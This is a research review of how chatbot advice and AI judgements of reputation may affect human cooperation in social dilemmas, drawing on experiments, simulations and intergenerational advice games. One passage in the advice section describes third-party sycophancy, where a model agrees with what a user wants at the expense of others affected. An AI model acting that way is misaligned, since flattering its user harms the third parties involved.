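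Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, found a similar gap in advice from GPT-3.5, a slightly later model. The advice took account of reciprocity but not of strategic risk, the danger that the other side won't cooperate.

The largest comparison with people is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Models either gave advice or answered as a participant would, and their answers were compared with those of 285 Americans. In collective action problems, which pit self-interest against the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. The study used nine such problems, including whether to save water during a drought, and tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan,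 2025).

In a separate set of moral dilemmas, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers phrased the question. If the same bias affects collective action problems, the advice could depend on how a person asks. A model that answered "no" to both "Should I pay my full share?" and "Would it be all right to pay less?" would be advising the person to pay less in the first case and to pay in full in the second. The bias appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot but not in the version without that training.

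The limited evidence therefore suggests that models lean towards advising cooperation. But these studies described the problem neutrally, whereas real users often reveal what they would like to do, and sycophantic models tend to agree. In a social dilemma, that agreement harms the other people involved. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) calls this third-party sycophancy and tests for it in medical advice, where a model may give in to a carer against the patient's interests. A similar test for social dilemmas would keep the payoffs fixed, vary only what the user seems to want, and record how often the advice changes.

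### How models judge other people

People also ask chatbots about each other's behaviour, and the answers could affect cooperation by changing people's reputations. In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation, even if they will never meet again, because helping earns the helper a good reputation too. Whether this sustains cooperation depends on which actions people regard as good.

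Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave each of 21 models 43,200 prompts. In every prompt, one person either helps or refuses to help another, and the model must then rate the first person as "good" or "bad". The prompt also assigns the model a prior opinion of the second person. The names, wording and kind of help varied across prompts.

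When the second person had a good reputation, every model except Llama 2 7B generally rated helping as good and refusing as bad. The models' ratings differed when that person had a bad reputation. Suppose Ben never pays for the gravel, and now asks Ana to help him move a sofa. Theorists distinguish four norms for judging Ana. The last column shows how well cooperation did under each norm in a simulation by Pires and colleagues.

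| Norm | Ana helps Ben | Ana refuses | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | about 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 0.75 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 0.96 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 0.24 |

Under image scoring, Ana's reputation depends only on what she did. Under simple standing, she can refuse to help someone who doesn't deserve it without harming her reputation. Under stern judging, she must refuse. Under shunning, dealing with Ben at all gives her a bad reputation.

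Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. GPT-4o almost always approved of helping a person with a bad reputation, and it approved of refusing to help one in 68.5% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of refusing in 62.1% of cases, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku in 13.5%. In most model families, larger and newer versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, approving of 26.5% of those who helped and 82.6% of those who refused.

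### What happens when everyone uses such a norm

The simulation has 100 players who meet in pairs. One of them can pay a cost to give the other a benefit, which is five times as large in the main results. Each player follows one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only people with a good reputation. Everyone else watches and updates the helper's or refuser's reputation according to the norm. Players occasionally compare themselves with another player and may copy that player's strategy, with probability

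1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much more the other player earns. They copy someone who earns the same half the time, and someone who earns 2 points more 88% of the time. A few switch strategies at random. The cooperation index is the share of encounters in which one player helps the other, averaged over the long run.

A short calculation shows why the norms lead to such different results. In the simulation, players who mean to help fail 1% of the time, and observers record the wrong reputation 1% of the time. Suppose everyone helps only people with a good reputation, and let g be the share of players who have one. A player who meets a good partner helps, and comes out with a good reputation about 98% of the time. A player who meets a bad partner refuses. Under image scoring that looks bad, so only an observer's mistake, 1% of the time, leaves the player with a good reputation. The share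 of good reputations settles where

g = 0.98g + 0.01(1 − g),

which gives g = 1/3. Under simple standing, refusing a bad partner is fine, so 0.99 replaces 0.01 and g rises to 98%. Image scoring penalises the very people who refuse to reward free-riders, and a few accidents are enough to ruin most players' reputations.

The index also depends on which strategies spread. Stern judging gives the same 98% in this calculation but does better than simple standing in the simulation. This is probably because players who help everybody keep a good reputation under simple standing, so they can multiply until free-riders exploit them. Under stern judging, players who help free-riders get a bad reputation. Shunning gives the same one third as image scoring and is worse for cooperation because players who help everybody lose their good reputations too.

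Models don't follow these norms exactly, and small departures can matter. GPT-4o's norm looks close to simple standing, but it produced little cooperation. GPT-4o approved of 19.7% of people who refused to help someone with a good reputation, so free-riders it judged would often keep a good reputation themselves.

The results so far assume that everyone agrees on who has a good reputation. Pires and colleagues also ran the simulation with private reputations, where each player has their own opinion of every other player, and the ranking of the norms reversed. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm, the best of those tested with public reputations, dropped to nearly zero. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, cooperation stayed moderate.

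Disagreements multiply when a judgement depends on an earlier one. For example, Ana thinks badly of Ben and refuses to help him. Carla thinks well of Ben, so she now thinks badly of Ana and refuses to help her, and Ana's friends hold that against Carla. Under image scoring, everyone, including Carla, would think badly of Ana because they all saw her refuse, and their opinions of Ben wouldn't matter.

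Conversations with chatbots may be closer to the private case. Ana will tell the chatbot about Ben's unpaid share, while Carla may not know about it, so the same model could give them opposite verdicts. But neighbours gossip, which brings their opinions closer together.

### What the simulation assumes

Pires and colleagues' boldest assumption is that every player consults the model and fully adopts its judgement, and they acknowledge that people may not treat such advice this way. Landes, Francis and Everett examined how people revise moral judgements after advice from a language model, and summarise their answer in the paper's title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

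People's norms would shift even if they adopted a model's judgements only some of the time. GPT-4o approves of refusing to help a person with a bad reputation 68.5% of the time. Suppose people approve 20% of the time on their own, but adopt GPT-4o's verdict in 40% of cases. They would then approve 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 68.5% = 39.4% of the time. Whether this helped or harmed cooperation would depend on their original norms. Pires and colleagues did not measure people's own norms, so their simulation can be used to rank the models but not to determine whether replacing human judgement with the models' judgement would raise or lower cooperation.

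The simulation also gives everyone the same model, and it relies on one-word verdicts that a model might not give in conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, often declined to answer "good" or "bad", especially about people who had refused to help, and the researchers had to exclude those replies. Forced choices can also depend on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Pires and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many wordings, but a user sees only one answer.

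Added instructions can change a model's norm, though not always in the intended direction. In one version, Pires and colleagues told models that their opinion could affect whether others help in future and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All the models they examined moved towards image scoring. That is sensible when reputations are private, but when they are public it is a poor choice for a model like Phi-4, which started about halfway between image scoring and simple standing and so moved towards the less cooperative norm. When asked to consider whether their opinion rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal, all the models became harsher on people who refused.

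Two other instructions had less predictable effects. One was a question about what the model would have done in the first person's place, and the other was about what would happen if everyone judged as it did. The second made Llama 3.1 8B answer "bad" in every situation, even about people who had helped someone with a good reputation. A company that wants its chatbot to support cooperation therefore can't assume that an instruction to do so will work.

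### One adviser for many people

More than a billion people now use AI systems, and a small number of models answer most of their questions, so a small error in one model's advice can shift many people's choices in the same direction. Suppose a thousand people in public goods games each ask a different friend how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. The friends' suggestions are centered on the best answer, with a standard deviation of 5 tokens. If their errors are independent, the average recommendation will typically be off by 5/√1000, or about 0.16 tokens. If all thousand people instead ask a model that recommends 1 token too few, the average recommendation will be 1 token too low, and it would be just as low for a million people.

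Having several models helps only a little. If four equally popular models had independent errors, typically of 1 token each, their average recommendation would typically be off by 1/√4, or half a token, however many people used them. And the errors are probably not independent, because companies train their models on similar text and in similar ways. For example, the 21 models in Pires and colleagues' study gave nearly unanimous ratings of people who refuse to help someone with a good reputation.

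Friends' errors are also correlated, because people who grew up in the same place and read the same news share many assumptions. A whole town can believe that only fools pay their share without a chatbot spreading the idea. Shared tendencies also aren't always harmful. If chatbots lean towards cooperation, as the few studies of advice suggest, they could give cooperative advice to many people whose friends would have told them to look after themselves.

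The clearest difference between chatbots and friends is how quickly their advice can change. When a company replaces its model, all its users get the new model's tendencies at about the same time, whereas people's friends rarely all change their minds at once. Affonso's figures for OpenAI and Google show that models' play can shift by about 50 percentage points in either direction within a few generations. If advice shifted as much, a large share of the population would start getting different recommendations within weeks.

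## Do people cooperate less when others may be taking AI advice?

Chatbot advice can also change the behaviour of people who never ask for it. Suppose a retired teacher on the private road, who does not use AI, has always paid her full share for the gravel. She hears that the other three households now ask a chatbot about their bills. If she thinks a chatbot would tell them to pay less, she will expect less money in the fund and may pay less herself. In the earlier model of the prisoner's dilemma, her m stays the same and her p falls.

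This indirect effect depends on what she thinks the chatbot recommends, so it could lower cooperation even if the chatbot tells all her neighbours to pay in full.

It isn't clear what people expect from AI advice. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess. Players who reason it through fully all pick zero. People picked zero more often against language models than against other people. Of 11 who did so, 6 said the models could reason their way to zero, but 4 said they expected the models to cooperate, since everyone who picks zero shares the prize. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. A utilitarian adviser would recommend contributing everything in a public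 goods game, because that earns the group the most.

### The experiment in Bonn

Atella-Suri and Kube tested the indirect route in April 2026, in a preregistered online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Everyone played the four-player public goods game once and then the weakest-link game once, with the payoffs given earlier. They could contribute up to 20 tokens in the first game and up to 20 hours of effort in the second.

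Before each game, a message told the players who could use AI. One group learned that nobody in their group of four was allowed to. A second group learned that they themselves were not allowed to, but that some of the other members might be. A third group was free to use AI and learned that some others might not be. These were the average results:

| | Nobody may use AI | Only others may use AI | Player may use AI too |
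|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| **Public goods game (tokens)** | | | |
| Contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 | 7.06 |
| Expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 | 6.39 |
| Appropriate, in own view | 7.26 | 6.47 | 6.06 |
| Appropriate, in others' view (guess) | 8.64 | 6.61 | 6.54 |
| **Weakest-link game (hours)** | | | |
| Effort | 12.62 | 10.40 | 10.84 |
| Expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 | 9.30 |
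| Appropriate, in own view | 10.98 | 8.85 | 8.70 |
| Appropriate, in others' view (guess) | 10.05 | 9.03 | 8.46 |

The first two columns isolate the indirect route, because neither group could use AI and they differed only in what they knew about the other members. When others might use AI, contributions were 2.14 tokens lower than the 9.53 in the other group (about 22%), and effort was 2.22 hours lower than 12.62 (about 18%). The paper reports these reductions as 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower figures.

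The players also felt less close to group members who could use AI. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to these members at 5, compared with 6.2 for group members when nobody could use AI.

Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the drop in contributions, but they had expected effort to rise in the weakest-link game. Full effort is worthwhile in that game if everyone gives it, so they thought players would be more confident in group members who had access to sound AI advice.

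A small loss of confidence in the other members could explain the opposite result. Suppose each of the other three independently gives either 20 hours or zero. Full effort then earns 32 if all three give 20 and nothing if any of them gives zero, while giving nothing always earns 20. If each has a 90% chance of giving 20, the chance that all three do is 0.9³ = 0.73, and full effort earns 23.3 on average. If each has an 85% chance, full effort earns only 19.7 on average, so the player does better by giving nothing.

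The players had reason to be unsure whether other people's chatbots would recommend selfishness, because the advice depends on the chatbot. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the games to two chatbots, 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing to the public good 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and contributing everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended zero effort 81 times, whereas Gemini recommended full effort 95 times. ChatGPT's answers also differ from those of older models, which earlier studies found gave cooperative advice.

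### How firm is the result?

The experiment was fairly small. Based on the averages and their spread, the 95% confidence interval for the change in contributions runs from a drop of 4.4 tokens to a rise of 0.1. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.042) in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, which is easier to pass than a two-sided test. The interval for effort runs from a drop of 4.4 hours to almost no change.

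The message about AI also told players that others might be allowed to use it when they weren't. Some may have contributed less because this seemed unfair, and might have reacted the same way to a rule that let only others use a calculator. The third group provides some evidence against this explanation. Its members could use AI, so they didn't have this reason to feel unfairly treated, but they contributed about as little as players who couldn't.

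The third group's results are hard to interpret on their own because the researchers did not verify who used AI. Its members may have followed selfish advice, expected others to follow it, or both. But the second group, whose players had no AI of their own, already contributed 2.14 tokens less than the first, and the third contributed only 0.33 less than the second. If the pattern holds in larger samples, studies that compare chatbot users with non-users could miss most of the effect, because both would have lowered their contributions.

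### Beliefs or preferences?

A player who contributes less when others may use AI might expect them to contribute less, or might be less willing to reciprocate what they give. To separate these explanations, Atella-Suri and Kube also asked players how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, as Fischbacher and Gächter had. Lower expectations alone would not change the answers, because each question states what the others contribute, but less willingness to reciprocate would lower them.

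The answers changed little. The share of conditional cooperators was 73% when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might, and the share of free-riders was almost the same. In the weakest-link game, the answers were almost identical in the two groups. Players therefore seem to have remained willing to match others, which suggests that they contributed less because of what they believed about the group.

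Conditional cooperators did match others somewhat less closely when those others might use AI. After adjusting for beliefs and personal characteristics, they gave about 0.80 tokens more for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.94 when nobody could use AI. But their answers also started 0.75 tokens higher. If the others gave 8 tokens on average, close to what players actually expected, the two differences would almost cancel out, leaving a gap of

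0.75 − 0.14 × 8 = −0.37 tokens.

That is far less than the 2.14-token drop in contributions. The gap would reach 2 tokens only if the others contributed everything they had.

The measured beliefs explain the results well in the weakest-link game. Players whose group members might use AI expected others to give 2 hours less effort, and the effort they considered appropriate was also 2 hours lower. They gave 2.2 hours less overall, but only 0.4 hours less when compared with players who held the same beliefs.

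In the public goods game, the measured beliefs do not explain the drop in contributions. Players expected only 0.5 tokens less from the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their guess about what others considered appropriate fell by 2 tokens, but players who guessed lower did not contribute less once their other beliefs were taken into account. The drop was 2.5 tokens after adjusting for beliefs, slightly larger than without the adjustment, and 2.2 tokens after also adjusting for closeness and attitudes to AI.

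One possible explanation is that players became less certain about how much the others would contribute, without changing their best guess. Someone who expects 8 tokens from each of the others may contribute less if the real number could be anywhere from 0 to 20 than if it is probably between 6 and 10. The questions about each possible average contribution remove this uncertainty, which would explain why players' answers to them barely changed.

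The question about expectations may also have missed part of the change. It asked what most participants in the study had contributed, not what the player's own group would contribute. Players also answered it after choosing, so their choices may have influenced their answers. To test whether beliefs cause the drop, researchers would have to change those beliefs directly, for example by telling some players what the other players' chatbot had recommended.

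### Studies with different results

Three other studies suggest that the effect is smaller, or that it appears only in some situations.

| Study | What the AI did | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atella-Suri and Kube | might advise other group members | one | 2.14 of 20 tokens lower |
| Shen and colleagues | could advise a known partner | one | 34% cooperated, compared with 36% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | decided for the partner | one | 49% cooperated, compared with 56% |
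| Mutzner and colleagues | supposedly played as a group member | ten | 0.4 of 100 tokens lower |

Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, gave one player in a pair access to a chatbot and told both players who had it. Of the 484 valid participants, 188 played a prisoner's dilemma and the rest played a trust game. Overall cooperation did not change significantly. In the prisoner's dilemma, 34% of players cooperated when only their partner had the chatbot, compared with 36% of players in the same role when neither had it.

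These percentages come from about 50 players in each group, so the confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Even in the pairs without a chatbot, where both players were in identical positions, 48% of those labelled A cooperated, compared with 36% of those labelled B. The study could easily have missed a drop of about 8 points, which would equal the drop found in Bonn in relative terms.

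Shen and colleagues conclude that players without AI saw assisted partners as less warm and more competitive. The evidence about warmth is weaker than this suggests. In the trust game, first players without AI rated the warmth of an assisted partner at 0.47, while their partners rated them at 0.65. But the gap was just as large when neither player had AI (0.50 and 0.68), so it probably came from the roles. The first player risks losing everything to the second, and so has good reason to see the second as cold. In the prisoner's dilemma, players without AI did rate their partners as more competitive (0.69) than the assisted players rated theirs (0.56).

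Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, let ChatGPT make the partner's decision. The partner was still a real person who received the earnings. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 56% when a person was deciding. In the stag hunt, the figures were 70% and 76%.

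Their caution was misplaced, because this early version of ChatGPT cooperated every time in both games. In the stag hunt, players earn the most when both cooperate, so those who chose the cautious option against ChatGPT earned less than they could have.

The drop disappeared when people didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding. They expected others to hand over decisions to ChatGPT, which others did 41% of the time, but they behaved as if they were facing a person. This part of the study most resembles the Bonn experiment, where players also knew only that others might be using AI, but the two had opposite results.

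Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested whether labelling a player as human or AI matters when people play repeatedly. The 236 participants in the final sample played a public goods game in groups of three, with a computer program as the fourth member. The researchers told some groups that the fourth member was a human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute up to 100 tokens and then saw only the group's total.

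Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. They averaged 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label (90% confidence interval from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher). The label also made no detectable difference to what players considered appropriate, or to whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

The program's behaviour made no clear difference to contributions either, whether it always gave everything, matched the group's previous average or never gave anything. If players barely noticed whether the fourth member was generous or a free-rider, it is less surprising that they ignored its label.

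### Why might the results disagree?

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. The interval in Mutzner and colleagues' study extends to a drop of 3.75 tokens out of 100, which is equivalent to 0.75 tokens out of 20. The Bonn interval includes a drop that small, so a real but modest effect could have looked large in one study and absent in the other.

The number of possible AI users in each group could also matter. In Bonn, any or all of the other three members might have been using AI, whereas in Mutzner and colleagues' groups only one of the other three carried the AI label. The number of possible AI users could also help explain why uncertainty lowered cooperation in Bonn but not in Dvorak and colleagues' pairs. If each person has a 40% chance of using AI, a player with one partner has a 40% chance of facing an AI user, but a player with three partners has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of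 facing at least one.

The experiments also differ in fairness. Dvorak and colleagues' participants could hand over their own decisions to ChatGPT in some rounds, as their partners could, whereas the Bonn players had no access to AI while others might use it. In Shen and colleagues' trust game, players rated the game's fairness at 53 out of 100 when only the second player had the chatbot, compared with 64 when nobody did.

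Feedback after each choice may also matter. The Bonn players had only the message about AI to guide them, whereas Mutzner and colleagues' players soon learned how much their group was giving. Mutzner and colleagues argue that a label has little influence when people see the group's total but not who gave what.

Playing repeated rounds does not by itself make people ignore AI labels. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and at least two had to agree. Everyone was human, but some were labelled as AI to the other players. In groups with both human and AI labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, and the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

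In a public goods game, a player who distrusts one AI-labelled member can only contribute less to the whole group, including the two humans. A bargainer can offer less to a particular person. That may be why a single label mattered in bargaining but not in Mutzner and colleagues' groups.

The gap in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment was also nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human (£0.148 per round) as when they described it as acting independently (£0.160). But an AI acting on someone's behalf makes the decision, which an adviser would leave to the person. None of the three studies with different results tests the situation of the teacher, who knows that several neighbours may be taking advice but doesn't know what the advice is.

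### How a small drop could grow

All the Bonn players chose once in each game. On the private road, people see how much money came in last year and adjust. The calculation used earlier for Fischbacher and Gächter's students can also show what this could do to a small initial drop. Suppose each person contributes

a + s × (expected average contribution),

where a is what they would give if they expected nothing from others, and s is how strongly they respond to their expectations. If everyone's expectations come true, the average contribution c must satisfy c = a + sc, so it settles at

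c = a / (1 − s).

With a = 5 and s = 0.5, people contribute 10 tokens on average. If a falls to 4, they contribute 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 in the next round. They then expect 9 and contribute 8.5, then 8.25, and eventually settle at 8, so a 1-token drop in a lowers the average contribution by 2 tokens.

The extra drop also affects people who never took advice. Suppose half the population asks a chatbot and its advice lowers their a from 5 to 3, while the others stay at 5. The average a is then 4, so the average contribution again settles at 8. The chatbot users give 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 tokens, and the rest give 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, which is 1 less than before.

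If people wrongly believe that advice will make others contribute less, their pessimism fades once they see what others give, as long as s is below 1. Suppose a stays at 5 but everyone wrongly expects the average to fall to 8. They contribute 9, see that others did too, and then contribute 9.5, 9.75 and so on, back toward 10. If s were 1 and a were 0, as with the perfect conditional cooperators described earlier, contributions would stay at 8 indefinitely.

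The pessimism in Bonn might not have faded so easily, because it was accurate. Players who knew that others might use AI expected contributions of 7.28 tokens on average. They played in groups with people who could use AI, and players in these mixed groups contributed about 7.2 on average. Where nobody could use AI, players expected 7.79 tokens but contributed 9.53. If everyone had seen their group's results and played again, the gap between the two kinds of group could have grown, because contributions had matched the low expectations in the mixed groups and exceeded expectations in the groups without AI.

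The value s = 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With s = 0.8, a fall in a from 2 to 1 would lower the average from 10 tokens to 5. The answers of all the Bonn players in groups without AI imply an s of about 0.69, at which a lasting drop of 1 token in a would lower the average by 3.2 tokens. With Fischbacher and Gächter's average s of 0.425, the same drop in a would lower it by 1.7 tokens.

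People may respond differently when they react to real results instead of filling in a table. In Mutzner and colleagues' repeated game, players contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had given on average in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token that they had given themselves. If both responses are causal, a lasting drop of 1 token would grow to

1 / (1 − 0.14 − 0.28) = 1.7 tokens.

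The model also leaves out the usual decline in contributions over repeated games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a simulation without AI advice in which conditional cooperators' contributions fell from 48% of their money to 7%. If contributions end up near zero in every group, AI advice might affect the speed of the decline more than the final level.

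Only repeated play can show which of these patterns occurs. Researchers could run the Bonn public goods game for ten or twenty rounds, show players their group's total after each round, and ask what they expect others to contribute in the next. If groups that might contain AI users contributed less than other groups at first and then caught up, the players would have been too pessimistic about each other. If the gap stayed the same or widened while expectations fell, the indirect route would be a lasting threat to cooperation.

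## How does advice pass strategies from one generation of players to the next?

Most real groups outlast their members. When a house on the private road changes hands, the new owner doesn't know how the gravel fund works and may ask the seller what people usually pay. The answer can preserve a habit of paying in full, or of underpaying, long after the people who started it have moved away. Economists study this with intergenerational games, in which each group of players leaves advice for the group that replaces it. All the advisers in the experiments below were people, but the results bear on what a group might lose if newcomers asked a chatbot instead of other people.

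### Advice to a successor

In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, Schotter and Sopher (2000) had pairs of students play one round of a game and then leave. Each student recommended a choice to the person who would take over their role, and could add a written explanation. Students received their own earnings plus half of their successor's, so they had a reason to give useful advice. Players saw only the advice addressed to them, but knew that their opponent had received some too.

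The game was the battle of the sexes, a coordination game. Players A and B each choose 1 or 2. If both choose 1, A gets 150 francs (worth $6) and B gets 50. If both choose 2, A gets 50 and B gets 150. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Both players want to match, but A prefers matching on 1 and B prefers matching on 2.

Schotter and Sopher ran one long chain of pairs who had both advice and a full record of earlier results. After generation 52 they started two side branches. Players in one saw only the previous generation's result, and players in the other received no advice.

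| What players had | Generations | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and the full record | 81 | 58% |
| Advice and the last result only | 80 | 49% |
| The full record, no advice | 66 | 29% |

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of advice, because the main chain had a very good start. In its generations 46 to 81, roughly the period after the branches split off, pairs coordinated 44% of the time, less than the 50% expected if each player had tossed a coin. So advice mostly kept players from doing as badly as those without it, who tended to insist on the number that favoured them.

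Players usually advised their successors to repeat what had just worked. After a pair coordinated, even the player who got the smaller share recommended the same choice about nine times out of ten. Successors followed the advice they received about 70% of the time, and about half the time when it conflicted with the best reply to what they expected the opponent to do. Schotter and Sopher call this a puzzle, because the adviser had played only one round and knew almost nothing that the successor didn't.

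A convention could also collapse with no change in the rules or payoffs. Both players chose 2 in 17 of the first 24 recorded generations, in only 4 of the next 42, and in 10 of the last 15. A few players who ignored good advice, or a few advisers who recommended a change, were enough to cause a collapse.

The students also played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 francs and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Schotter (2023) writes in *Conventional Behavior and Bargaining* that advice helps a convention form in this kind of game too. Advisers rarely cited fairness to justify an offer, but they did cite it to justify rejecting one.

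Schotter and Sopher (2006), in *Trust and trustworthiness in games*, found that advice in a trust game lowered the amounts players sent to their partners but raised the amounts the partners sent back. Experienced players apparently warned the senders, who stood to lose money, and encouraged their partners to be honest. Money in the game grows only when it is sent, so cautious advice can cost both players money even while it makes people more trustworthy.

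### Advice or example?

Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, compared learning from other people's advice with learning from their actions. The computer drew a random number between −10 and 10 for each of eight players, who took turns guessing whether the eight numbers added up to more or less than zero. Some players saw only the previous player's guess, while others saw only the previous player's advice about what to guess.

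A careful player would use a predecessor's guess and a predecessor's advice in the same way. The first player should guess "more" if their own number is positive. The next player sees that guess and can infer that the first player's number is 5 on average, so they should also guess "more" unless their own number is below −5. Players named this cutoff before they saw their own number, which showed how much weight they gave to their predecessor's guess or advice. They earned $2 for a correct guess. Advisers earned another $1 if the next player was right, so they had no reason to recommend anything other than their own guess.

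Players leaned towards their predecessor's advice 74.1% of the time, but towards their predecessor's guess only 44.2%. They also chose correctly more often with advice, in 72.0% of cases instead of 62.5%. When the advice and the guess conflicted, players who saw both sided with the advice 60.2% of the time and against it 24.1%.

One possible reason is that advisers had seen their own number when they gave advice, but had set the cutoff that determined their guess before seeing it. Çelen and colleagues tested this with a version in which players saw their number before guessing. Players who could observe these better-informed guesses were still right only 63.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that having to give advice makes people think again, and that their successors realise this.

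In this task the adviser and the successor wanted the same thing, and there was a right answer. Neither is guaranteed in a social dilemma, where an adviser may have to choose between what is good for one player and what is good for the group.

### Private, public and common knowledge

Chaudhuri and colleagues used the intergenerational design to study a public goods game, with 317 people in New Zealand, India and the United States. Groups of five stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, a player received 10 tokens and put C of them into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. The player earned

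10 − C + 0.4 × (sum of all five contributions).

After the last round, each player wrote a message to a successor and suggested a first-round contribution. They later received half of that successor's earnings on top of their own.

The researchers delivered the messages in three ways. With private advice, each player read only their own predecessor's message. With public advice, everyone received a sheet with all five messages. With common knowledge of advice, everyone received the same sheet and the experimenter read it aloud. A fourth set of groups played without advice. The table shows contributions as a share of the tokens players had.

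| Advice | First round | Last round | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 75.0% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| Private | 67.8% | 24.1% | 47.8% |
| Public | 64.5% | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| None | 63.3% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

Contributions clearly rose only when advice was common knowledge. In the researchers' main analysis, groups with private or public advice did not differ detectably from groups with no advice. In the last round, when players had nothing further to gain from encouraging the others, 30% of players still contributed all 10 tokens if advice was common knowledge, compared with none if it was public.

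The gap is proportionally smaller in earnings than in contributions. Because the pot doubles, players earn an average of 10 tokens plus the average contribution, or 16.4 tokens per round with common knowledge and 14.8 with private advice. The highest possible average is 20.

### What the messages recommended

The messages developed differently in the three kinds of chain. Each cell below gives a generation's average contribution, followed by the average first-round contribution (in tokens) that its members recommended to their successors.

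| Advice | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 63%, then 8.4 | 75%, then 8.8 | 70%, then 9.3 |
| Private | 47.6%, then 6.8 | 57.5%, then 7.9 | 55%, then 6.3 |
| Public | 37.6%, then 7 | 31%, then 3 | 15.4%, then 3.4 |

Many players advised their successors to follow a flexible rule, such as starting high, watching what the others do and keeping most of the tokens by the end. In the later generations with common knowledge, almost everyone instead urged their successors to contribute everything in every round. One warned that "once one person starts cheating, it all breaks down." Close to 60% of the messages in these chains recommended contributing all 10 tokens, compared with less than 20% in the others. With public advice, nearly 40% of the messages recommended contributing nothing.

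The payment scheme may explain part of this. A private adviser influences one player. Each token that player holds back raises the player's earnings by 0.6 and the adviser's by 0.3, so an adviser who cares only about money should recommend free-riding. An adviser who addresses the whole group may influence all five players. If they all give one more token, each player earns 1 token more and each adviser earns an extra 0.5, so a self-interested adviser should recommend cooperation to the group.

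A chatbot that considers only its user's earnings is like the private adviser. But the payment scheme can't be the whole explanation, because many people who wrote for the public sheet recommended contributing nothing, even though they were also addressing all five successors.

### Beliefs and reading aloud

Chaudhuri and colleagues asked players to predict the first-round contributions of all five group members, including themselves, before and after they saw the advice. They conclude that strongly cooperative advice made players more optimistic about each other and so led them to contribute more. After the advice, the correlation between players' predictions and their own contributions was 0.72 with common knowledge, 0.55 with public advice and 0.54 with private advice. Part of each correlation is automatic because players' predictions included their own contributions, but this was true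 in all three conditions, so it does not explain why the correlation was strongest with common knowledge.

Players who received private advice contributed roughly 0.3 tokens more in the first round for each extra token their predecessor recommended. Players who saw all five messages contributed roughly 0.9 tokens more for each extra token in the average recommendation. By the last round, neither kind of advice had a detectable effect after controlling for the previous round's contributions.

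In between, contributions seem to have depended on how players reacted to each other. In all groups, people who had given more than the group's average cut back in the next round by about half the difference or more. People who had given less than average raised their contributions only when the advice was common knowledge, by about a quarter of the difference. That estimate is imprecise, but such increases would explain why contributions held up better with common knowledge, since the average must fall if generous players cut back and nobody gives more.

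The groups with common knowledge heard the advice read aloud, but they also received more cooperative messages. A fifth experiment separated the two effects by giving eight new groups the same five messages, taken from an earlier group in Auckland. The suggested contributions ranged from 5 to 10 tokens and averaged 7.6. Four groups only read the messages, and four also heard them read aloud. The groups that heard them contributed 64.5% of their tokens on average, compared with 51.5% for the groups that only read them.

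That 13-percentage-point difference is about half of the 27-point gap between common knowledge and public advice in the chains. The other half presumably came from the messages, which had become more cooperative in one kind of chain and less cooperative in the other.

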